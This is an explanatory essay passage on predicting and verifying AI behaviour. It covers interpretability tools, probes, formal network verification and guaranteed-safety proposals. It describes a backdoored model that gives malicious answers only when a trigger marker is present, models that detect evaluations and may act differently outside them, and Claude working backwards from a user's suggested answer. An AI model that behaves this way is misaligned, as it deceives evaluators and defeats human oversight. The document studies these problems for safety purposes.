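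Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular marker. It gave malicious answers to other questions when the marker was present and almost never without it. Testers who didn't know the marker would have been like someone pressing the wrong digits on Moore's lock, and would have seen almost no malicious answers.

### Tests that a model can recognise

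A machine may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Ordinary software can do this if somebody programs it to. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. The cars passed, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

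A language model can make such a check without anyone having programmed it. The training data include a lot of text about AI tests, and test prompts often look artificial. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) that Anthropic's new model stated more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test. Anthropic says that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a test that the AI Security Institute describes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a pre-release version considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

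A model that detects signs of a test may behave worse when there are none, or it may behave the same way. The usual statistics can't settle which, because running more recognisable tests only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in recognisable tests.

Developers can reduce the difference by using prompts from real users. Jones and colleagues point out that data from a trial release help with this, although people's requests will change over time. There may be few real examples of the most dangerous situations, in which case testers have to invent them.

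## Can readable mechanisms be found in trained networks?

Someone who can read the state table of Moore's combination lock doesn't have to try a million codes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hope to gain a similar advantage by reading a trained network's weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this work with behavioural research, which treats a network as a black box.

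It is hard to tell whether an interpretation of a network's internal workings is correct. Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that researchers have no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and the microprocessor study showed that repeatable experiments can support a false one. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) recommends checking whether an interpretation predicts what the network will do under new conditions. An interpretation makes the network more predictable only if it meets a stricter standard and predicts behaviour on new inputs better than an observer could from the outputs alone.

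### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one small network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 as if on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 60 + 70 is 130, or one full turn plus 17 hours, so the answer is 17. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but still failed on the others. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it began to get nearly all of the others right.

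The network has roughly 226,000 weights. Nanda and colleagues found that together they carry out this method:

1. The network turns each number n into cos(wn) and sin(wn), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. This places n on a circle.
2. It combines the values for a and b to get the position of their sum: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).
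3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc).
4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores.

The score in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. With only one circle, the highest-scoring wrong answer would get 0.998. If all five circles count equally, their scores add up to 5 for the right answer and no more than 2.6 for any other.

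The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, and when they removed all the others, it did slightly better than before. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's cut the already tiny error on pairs the network had not been trained on by about four fifths.

The account is thorough, but it hardly helps anyone predict the network's answers, because a person who knows the task can do the sum and a computer can run the network on all 12,769 pairs in a moment. The account was more useful for following the training. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did when it kept only the five frequencies. This measure improved steadily while the network was still getting most of the pairs it had not been trained on wrong, so it showed a change before the outputs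 did. But the researchers knew what to measure only because they had analysed how a trained network did the task.

Other networks may use the same method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found these identities in an image-generating network that does the same kind of addition with pictures. However, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention, the component that moves information between tokens, can learn a different method for this task. Researchers therefore still have to check which method a particular network uses, even when they know the task.

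### Why single units have several meanings

A language model's layers contain millions of units called neurons, each of which adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret than if one responded only to Texas and another only to rhymes. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features (properties of the input that the network tracks) than it has dimensions (numbers to store them in).

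Researchers at Anthropic gave the first clear demonstration in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours that have to share two dimensions. One solution is to give the colours directions 120 degrees apart:

red = (1, 0), green = (−0.5, 0.87), blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

If several colours are present, the layer stores the sum of their directions. To find out how much of a colour is there, the network multiplies the stored numbers by that colour's numbers, adds the two products, and replaces any negative result with 0. The results are:

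| Colours present | Red reading | Green reading | Blue reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red, green and blue | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single colour comes through perfectly, two together come through at half strength, and three together cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only if the colours rarely appear together. Most features of text rarely do, since few passages mention Texas and even fewer mention both Texas and rabbits. A layer with thousands of dimensions also has room for a great many directions that are nearly perpendicular and so interfere very little.

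The first of the two stored numbers is −0.5 for both green and blue, so someone who looks only at that number can't tell them apart. The 4,117th output of layer 37 in Llama 70B may be ambiguous in the same way. Its value, 0.83, may be a small part of many features, each spread over thousands of other outputs.

The demonstration used very small networks, and *Toy Models of Superposition* says it is unclear how much of the result carries over to real ones. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* reports that some recognisable features have a more complicated shape than a single direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews the theory, which is mainly about how wide a layer must be for another part of the network to read the features back.

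### Building a dictionary of features

If features are directions and only a few are active at a time, a computer can search for them. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that takes a layer's outputs, x, converts them into a much longer list of feature values, and tries to rebuild x from that list. Researchers train it to minimise

|x − rebuilt x|² + λ · (a penalty for active features)

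where λ sets how heavily activity counts. The penalty pushes most feature values to zero. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "Texas".

A transcoder is similar, but it learns to reproduce what a layer's neurons do to their input, so it can take their place. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built one with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic had released in 2024. On average, about 235 of these features are active for each token. The researchers use them to draw an attribution graph, which is a diagram of how the model arrived at one particular token:

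1. They run the prompt and swap the neurons for features. Wherever the features fail to reproduce the neurons' output, they add a correction called an error node. They leave attention exactly as it was in the original run.
2. For every pair of active features, they calculate how much the earlier one contributed to the later one, by multiplying its value by the strength of the connection.
3. They delete the weakest parts. This usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes and about a fifth of the explanation.
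4. They group related features by hand and propose a mechanism.
5. They strengthen or suppress those features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph implies.

The last step matters because the features might give the right output by a different route from the neurons they replace.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or found the state first and then its capital. The graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". It also showed a weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin.

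When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model's output changed to other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for "capital", the output was no longer a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the output was "Sacramento".

The graph thus let the researchers correctly predict what an altered model would do, and no list of past answers could have shown them which numbers to alter. The graph is less useful for predicting the unaltered model, because anyone who has seen Haiku name a few capitals would expect it to answer "Sacramento" when the prompt mentions Oakland.

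Another of their graphs comes closer to meeting the test. A user asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggestion, dividing 4 by 5 to get a "cosine" of 0.8. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that a different suggestion would lead to a different answer, and in new prompts it consistently did. A user could have discovered this without the graph by varying the suggestion, but the graph gave a reason to try that.

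### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from the successes and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Error nodes account for some of the missing part. With 30 million features, the transcoder still failed to reproduce 21.7 per cent of the neurons' output, on a standard measure of error. An error node has no label and no arrows leading into it, so it can't be traced back any further. In one test, a user asked in a mixture of capital and small letters for password-stealing software, and Haiku refused. Nearly everything active on the mixed-case words was an error node, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request.

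The graphs leave attention as it was in the original run, so they can miss steps that attention carries out. When asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, Haiku chose B. The graph attributed this to a feature that marks text following "(B)", but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945, because attention had done that. The graphs also normally omit inactive features, even though a model may make up an answer because something has switched off its "can't answer" features.

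An attribution graph describes one run, and researchers can draw it only after that run, so they can't use it to predict the output. A general map of the connections between features would be more useful for prediction. Ameisen and colleagues found such maps hard to understand, mainly because millions of features share the same space and many of the connections never affect anything.

The researchers had more success with arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses some features that respond to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and favour answers ending in 5, and others that estimate the size of the sum. These partial methods run in parallel, and almost none of the features represents the full answer until the last layers. The small network that adds on a circle is therefore a poor guide to how tidy a commercial model's mechanisms will be.

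### When a simpler tool does better

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether these could beat a simpler method at a useful task, recognising harmful requests to Google's Gemma 2 model. Some requests were disguised with tricks that get round a model's safeguards. The researchers trained their detectors on some tricks and tested them on others.

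The simpler method was a linear probe, which multiplies each of a layer's outputs by a weight and adds up the results. Given one harmful and one harmless request of an unfamiliar kind, it would rank them correctly about 999 times in 1,000. No single feature from a sparse autoencoder could separate even the training examples. A detector using about 20 features could, but it was clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar kinds of request. The team had expected it to do better, because a detector with only a few features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

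The features did help find a mistake in the data. One of the best at separating harmful from harmless requests was responding to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a separate study using many datasets, found that simple methods could uncover such patterns too, and that adding sparse autoencoders to them gave no consistent improvement. Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool.

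These results are evidence against one way of reading a network. A linear probe is another way, and its success shows that Gemma's layer outputs contain clear information about harmful intent. It doesn't provide a mechanism, because a long list of weights doesn't explain why the probe works. Recognising a harmful request is also different from predicting whether the model will comply with it.

### Training a network to be readable

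Another approach is to train networks so that their features are less tangled from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and forced almost all of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a feature over many neurons.

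For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do the task on its own. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One task was to close a piece of text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text.

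A second circuit decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two:

1. A detector responds to every opening bracket.
2. An attention head takes the average of the detector over all the tokens so far.
3. Another head compares this average with a threshold. If it is higher, the model writes two closing brackets.

Averaging seemed likely to make the model fail on long lists. Suppose it writes two closing brackets when the average is above 0.15. A list inside a list has two opening brackets, so after ten tokens the average is 0.2, and the model correctly writes two closing brackets. After 40 tokens the average is only 0.05, so the model should wrongly write one. Gao and colleagues tested long lists, and the model made this mistake, as predicted. Ordinary models of similar ability made it too. The model also closed a simple list with two brackets when the researchers put stray opening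 brackets in a comment before it.

This passes the test better than any attribution graph. Tests on short lists would have found no errors and given little reason to expect failure on long ones, much as Ariane 4's flights did not reveal the problem that arose on Ariane 5. The researchers found the failure by reading the mechanism, and the same failure occurred in networks they had not read.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the best models. Explaining each circuit by hand took a researcher about a day, and they chose circuits that looked simple. They also trained sparse models to run in step with ordinary ones, so that a change to a readable feature in the sparse model could be translated into a change in the ordinary one. In one test, such a change made the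 ordinary model much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work, reporting that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

### Comparing predictions from inside and outside

Few studies have directly compared an explanation of a network's internals with what an observer could learn from its outputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) used small networks trained to classify whether brackets match. In training, a network could get every answer right either by checking that there were as many opening as closing brackets or by checking that they were properly nested. The two rules give different answers for ")(", which has equal numbers of each but isn't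 properly nested.

Networks that showed a certain attention pattern on familiar examples usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. Their outputs on the familiar examples could not show which rule they would apply, because both rules gave the same answers there. But an observer who thought of testing ")(" could have found out without looking inside the network. In one version of the experiment, removing the attention pattern left the behaviour unchanged, so the pattern was a reliable sign of the rule but not its mechanism.

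Huang, Tao and colleagues tested larger language models in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). In one task, a model had to decide whether a price lies between two limits. The researchers knew from earlier work where the model stores the intermediate results. For each new prompt, they copied the stored values into runs on other prompts that the model had handled correctly. If the copied values led to the same answer there, the researchers predicted that the model's answer to the new prompt was right.

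They tried this on five tasks, with changes such as a lira sign in place of a dollar sign. On unfamiliar prompts, the method scored nearly 14 per cent better on average than earlier ones, including those that rely on the model's own output probabilities, so looking inside the model helped. However, the model has to process the new prompt first, so the method checks an answer rather than predicting it. It also works only where researchers have already found a mechanism.

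The most direct comparison is *Pando*, by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026). They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by hidden rules. Each input listed ten facts, and each rule used between one and four of them. An AI predictor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the other 90. Some models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, some gave a false explanation, and some were not trained to explain it.

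| What the predictor had besides the ten decisions | No explanation trained | False explanation | True explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 75.0% | 73.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 73.1% | 81.8% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 74.9% | 72.0% |
| An attribution graph | 73.3% | 75.5% | 70.7% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 78.7% | 79.4% |

The figures are the share of correct predictions, give or take about two percentage points. Relevance patching traces the output score back through the network to estimate how much each fact contributed. It was the best of the tools that examine the network's internals, followed by a simpler method of the same kind. Features and graphs gave no reliable benefit. They mostly reflected which facts were in the input, whether or not the rule used them.

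Relevance patching added about ten points when the predictor was given only three decisions, and less as the number of decisions grew. For rules that used four facts, no method scored much above 60 per cent. Relevance patching was still much better at identifying which facts mattered, but it did not reveal the exact thresholds.

Zhong and colleagues also tried a program that used only the ten decisions and the correct assumption that each rule was a short series of yes-or-no questions. It scored 77.1 per cent on the models with no training in explaining, higher than both features and graphs. Knowing the kind of rule to look for helped a little under half as much as the best information about the models' internals.

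These results may understate what sparse features can do, because the hidden rules were artificial and Zhong and colleagues used ready-made dictionaries for Gemma, which may lack features for rules that later training added. But anyone checking a commercial model would have a much larger model to search and wouldn't know whether it contained a hidden rule. The researchers also let an AI agent look for better methods. In about 25 hours and 78 experiments, it improved on relevance patching by only one or two points.

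### Taking the weights apart

Some researchers think dictionaries decompose the wrong thing. Features describe the numbers that pass through a network, which Goodfire, an interpretability company, compares to the model's thoughts. Reading these numbers doesn't reveal the computation that produced them, which depends on the weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) present a way to split a language model's weights into simple parts, then study how the parts work together on particular inputs.

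This is among the most ambitious results of 2026. In an announcement carried by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), its developers say they consider the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". They doubt that most other methods of isolating a network's parts find ones the network uses. If they are right, the method removes an important weakness of attribution graphs, which depend on a substitute for the network. A comparison like *Pando* is still needed to test whether someone with the parts can predict more than someone with the outputs.

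Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing the feature will change the model's behaviour. Such predictions would save researchers from testing features one by one. Like the swap of Texas for California, though, they concern what happens when somebody intervenes.

### How much reading to expect

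Researchers disagree about how far this work can go. Optimists expect to be able to read models reliably eventually. Gao and colleagues propose building readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and using the circuits they find as a guide to what to look for in stronger models. They expect to need AI to do much of the labelling. The tools have improved quickly, which supports the optimists. Before 2025, nobody had traced the steps a commercial model takes to get from Dallas to Austin.

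Smith and colleagues argue that an approximate understanding of a model may be enough to debug a strange failure or find out whether the model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. They doubt that current dictionaries capture a model's true concepts, and are unsure whether such concepts exist. They see linear probes as a way to monitor models already in use that takes little computation. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* likewise argues for judging methods by measurable improvements on useful tasks, but accepts that better sparse autoencoders may still be worth having.

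A finding from July 2026 may help the practical approach. According to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which relays Anthropic's research feed, Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, alongside a much larger volume of automatic processing. If the reasoning that matters most for safety passes through that small set, researchers could concentrate on it, though the automatic processing may still affect what the model does.

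Doubters think there may be no short explanation of how a trained network works. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott called the search for one a "misguided quest" in the title of a 2025 essay. Gao and colleagues also consider it possible that capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

The doubters are surely right that a complete account of a model that has learned many facts would be too long for a person to read. A few lines can describe 226,000 weights that add on a circle because the task is simple to describe. But no formula generates the capitals of the world, so a complete account of a model that has learned them must list them, along with everything else the model has learned. Optimists can accept this, because a computer could search the list, much as computers check proofs that are too long for people.

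The main disagreement is over whether single behaviours, such as deceiving a user, have short accounts. The bracket counter shows that some do, at least in a network trained to be readable. Ordinary networks had the same weakness on long lists, so they may count brackets in a similar way, but nobody has extracted the same account from them. Attribution graphs gave little insight on three quarters of prompts, but the tool's known gaps could explain many of these failures, so they don't show that other behaviours lack short accounts. However, nobody has yet given a short account of deception that predicts when a commercial model will deceive, and the behaviours explained so far are mostly much simpler.

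Some predictions also need a more complete account than others. A company that wants to flag most harmful requests can use a linear probe without understanding how it works, but a developer who wants to be sure that no secret phrase will make a model misbehave needs a far more complete account. If the account leaves a fifth of the neurons' output in error nodes, the model's response to the phrase could depend on that fifth.

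## What can be proved about a trained network?

A developer who wants to rule out a secret phrase could look for a proof instead of a readable account of how the network works, as seL4's engineers did for their kernel. In one respect, proving things about a network is easier than proving things about a kernel, because software can analyze the simple operations of a forward pass without anyone knowing what the weights mean. But a proof also needs a specification of what the network should do, and training doesn't produce one.

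### Specifications for networks

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual form of a proof about a trained network. Someone chooses a set of inputs X and a set of unacceptable outputs S, and the verifier, a program that searches for proofs, tries to show that no input in X produces an output in S.

Suppose a network labels small colour pictures, each stored as 3,072 brightness values from 0 to 255. For one picture of a frog, X could contain every picture whose values all differ from the original's by at most 1. S would contain every output in which some other label scores at least as high as "frog". The pictures in X look the same to people, but there are about 10^1,466 of them, too many to test one by one.

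A proof of this property covers one picture and pictures nearly identical to it. It doesn't cover other frog pictures, and nobody knows how to write a formula for the set of all frog pictures.

Broader specifications are possible when the inputs have a clear physical meaning. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 prototype networks that warn unmanned aircraft about collisions. Each network receives five numbers describing the aircraft and an intruder, and advises whether to turn. One specification was that the network always reports no conflict if the intruder is far enough away.

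### Carrying intervals through a network

A very small network shows how such proofs work. It has two inputs, a and b, each between −1 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = max(0, a + b)

h2 = max(0, a − b)

output = h1 + h2

A ReLU, a very common type of unit, is "on" if the sum inside it is positive and "off" otherwise. Suppose the specification is that the output never exceeds 2.5.

The simplest method replaces each number with an interval:

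1. a + b lies between −2 and 2, so h1 lies between 0 and 2.
2. a − b also lies between −2 and 2, so h2 lies between 0 and 2.
3. The output therefore lies between 0 and 4.

This is correct but too loose to prove the specification. An output of 4 would require b to be 1 in the first unit and −1 in the second. The intervals do not reflect that both units receive the same b. In a network with many layers, the intervals usually get looser with each layer.

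Splitting each unit into its on and off cases gives the exact answer, because the output is then a simple sum in every case:

| First unit | Second unit | Output | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (a + b) + (a − b) = 2a | 2 |
| on | off | a + b | 2 |
| off | on | a − b | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

The output never exceeds 2, so the network meets the specification. But each additional unit can double the number of cases. The collision networks have 300 units each, so each can have up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90.

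### Why no method is known to be always fast

Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in NP. The problem is in NP because once someone has guessed which units are on, only linear inequalities remain, and computers can solve those quickly.

To see why it is so hard, one can build a network that contains a 3-SAT problem. For the condition "a or b or not c", a unit calculates max(0, c − a − b). If all inputs are 0 or 1, the result is 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. The first output adds up one such unit for each condition. A second output, using two more units per variable, is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. Both outputs can be 0 together only if some setting of the variables satisfies all the conditions, so a fast verifier for every network would also be a fast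 method for 3-SAT. (The result does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it survived the refutation.)

As with SAT solvers, the worst case may not be typical. Earlier tools could handle a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues wrote a program that splits a unit only when it can't make progress otherwise, and found that the program could often ignore most units. It proved several properties of the collision networks, though some checks took days and others never finished.

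### Branch and bound

The best current tools combine bounds with splitting. They use tighter bounds than plain intervals, based on straight lines. For any z between −2 and 2, max(0, z) is at most (z + 2)/2. In the small network, this gives

output ≤ (a + b + 2)/2 + (a − b + 2)/2 = a + 2 ≤ 3

The two b's cancel, so the bound falls from 4 to 3. That still isn't enough to prove that the output stays below 2.5, so the tool splits the first unit:

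1. If the first unit is off, the output is just h2, which is at most 2. The tool doesn't need to split the second unit here.
2. If the first unit is on, the bound is still 3, so the tool splits the second unit too. The output is then 2a or a + b, and either is at most 2.

The proof takes three cases instead of four. In a larger network, ruling out one branch early can eliminate billions of cases. Engineers call this method branch and bound. The tools also search for an input that violates the specification, since finding one immediately proves that the network fails it.

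A tool that relies on bounds alone may fail to approve a network that meets the specification, just as the Java compiler may reject a correct program. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that verifiers are usually designed with this limitation so that they can handle large networks.

### How far the tools have come

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

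| Networks | Property | Weights in each network | What α,β-CROWN found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | Suitable advice in a range of situations | 13,000 | 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples for 186 questions |
| Database and video-streaming tools | Limited errors, or a larger output for a larger input | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 proofs for 194 questions |
| VGG16, which labels photographs | Same label after small changes to chosen pixels | 138 million | 18 proofs for 18 questions |
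| Traffic-sign readers | Same label after small changes to the picture | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 counterexamples and no proofs for 45 questions |
| Two small vision transformers | Same label if brightness values change by at most 1 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 proofs for 200 questions |

Results on the collision networks show how much the tools have improved. Three of the tools settled all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

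The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 was the largest network in the competition, but some of its specifications allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most units fixed as on or off. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller and were much harder to verify. Most language models are also transformers, which are networks built around attention. Attention multiplies together numbers that all depend on the input, so splitting units into on and off doesn't reduce it to simple sums. The organisers of this test also removed the easy pictures, so 123 out of 200 understates what the tool can do on ordinary ones.

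Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of these questions. This claim is hard to assess, because the test's designers had also removed the pictures with known counterexamples, and ACT gave ten wrong results elsewhere in the main track. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as Isabelle checks the proofs about seL4.

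Rounding is another reason a proved property can fail on a real machine. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the chip running the network rounds its results. A proof can therefore be wrong about the chip when an output is extremely close to the property's limit.

### From pictures to language models

Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 20,000 times as many weights as VGG16 and about 37 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. Verifiers would have to improve enormously to handle a network that large, and size isn't the only obstacle.

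Text has no obvious equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter, because changing one token can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while two quite different sentences can mean the same thing. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that if a verifier can only run the model, it would have to try every possible text in the worst case. To avoid this, someone has to write rules defining which texts are allowed, so that the verifier can reason about all those texts together.

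One VNN-COMP test for chatbots includes a small network that recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The designers take such a question, generate many rewordings, and use a language model to turn each into a point in 30-dimensional space. They then draw the smallest box that contains all the points. The specification requires the network to give the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662. But a counterexample may not match any real sentence, and a user's rewording may fall outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produced the points.

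*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019. It checked whether the model's next token would stay the same if the numbers representing the prompt shifted slightly. For a shift of 0.002, the method approved 54 per cent of 50 samples. Tests showed that some approvals were wrong, so the safety margin had to be increased, which reduced the share to 40 per cent. Because the new margin was chosen through testing, the remaining approvals are not proofs.

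### Shorter proofs from understood mechanisms

Verifiers work from a network's formula and ignore what the network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding how a network works makes a proof about it shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right for 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

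The models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copy the number that gets the most attention. If a sequence contains 58 and 60, for example, 60 gets about 12 times as much attention as 58.

The researchers wanted to prove that a model gets at least a certain share of sequences right. Running it on every sequence gives the exact share but makes the proof very long. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Consider the sequence 12, 40, 7, 25. If the model correctly outputs 40 whenever the other places contain only 25 and 12, or only 25 and 7, then it also outputs 40 when they contain all three numbers, because the mixture can't shift the output away from the right answer more than the worse of the two cases does. Checking sequences with at most three different numbers is therefore enough.

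Even shorter proofs use more of the mechanism. For example, they treat all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst one is present. The table gives averages over the 151 models. "Unexplained numbers" estimates how many more values someone would need to describe the model's behaviour fully, after accepting the proof's explanation.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained numbers |
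|---|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use most of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third needs 16 times fewer operations than the second, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower. The models' actual accuracy doesn't change, so the drop comes entirely from what each proof has to assume about the parts it leaves out.

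This makes proofs useful for grading explanations. If two explanations lead to equally long proofs, the one whose proof guarantees higher accuracy captures more of what the model does. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied this method to networks related to the one that adds on a circle. These networks learn tasks such as combining two reorderings of five objects, and the paper found that earlier explanations of them were incomplete. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method can test any explanation of a mechanism, wherever it came from.

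*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses verifiers to find circuits that are guaranteed to agree with the whole network throughout a region of inputs. Most methods for finding circuits check this agreement only on sampled inputs.

Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained errors are the main obstacle to larger proofs. They could describe each of several sets of weights by a simple pattern that left only small errors. But the model multiplies these sets together, and a proof has to cover the case where their errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. The bound gets looser as models get deeper. If each of Llama 70B's 80 layers could at worst double an error, the bound would grow by a factor of about 10^24, even if the errors mostly cancelled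 in practice.

The need to write proofs by hand was another obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how a computer could build proofs from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Researchers tried this on a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. They obtained meaningful bounds for single layers of neurons, but none for the whole model, because features that act on the same neuron cause errors that add up. They could reduce this interference by penalising it when they trained the crosscoder.

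### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, has looked for a way to avoid worst-case assumptions. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu describe one in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). A person or program estimates a quantity by assuming that its parts are unrelated, and revises the estimate whenever somebody points out a relationship between them.

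In the small network above, suppose a and b are random numbers between −1 and 1, and we want to estimate how often both hidden units exceed 1. Each does so one eighth of the time, so if we assume they are independent, we estimate that both do so one time in 64. But if a + b and a − b both exceed 1, their sum, 2a, exceeds 2, which is impossible because a is at most 1. Once we notice this, we revise the estimate to zero.

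Such estimates could be much closer to the truth than a worst-case bound when thousands of small errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues suggest them as a way around compounding errors. However, an estimate's accuracy depends on which relationships people have noticed. The one missed in the example made a harmless event look possible, but missing another could make a dangerous event look too unlikely to matter. The relationships behind a secret phrase would matter most, because someone designed the weights to respond to a very unlikely combination of tokens.

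### The dispute over guaranteed safety

A more ambitious proposal is to prove that an AI system's effects on the world will be acceptable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes a family of approaches with three parts: a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier to prove that the AI system meets the specification, according to the model. The paper argues that developers of sufficiently powerful or risky systems should have to provide such guarantees, because society already expects high safety standards of critical infrastructure.

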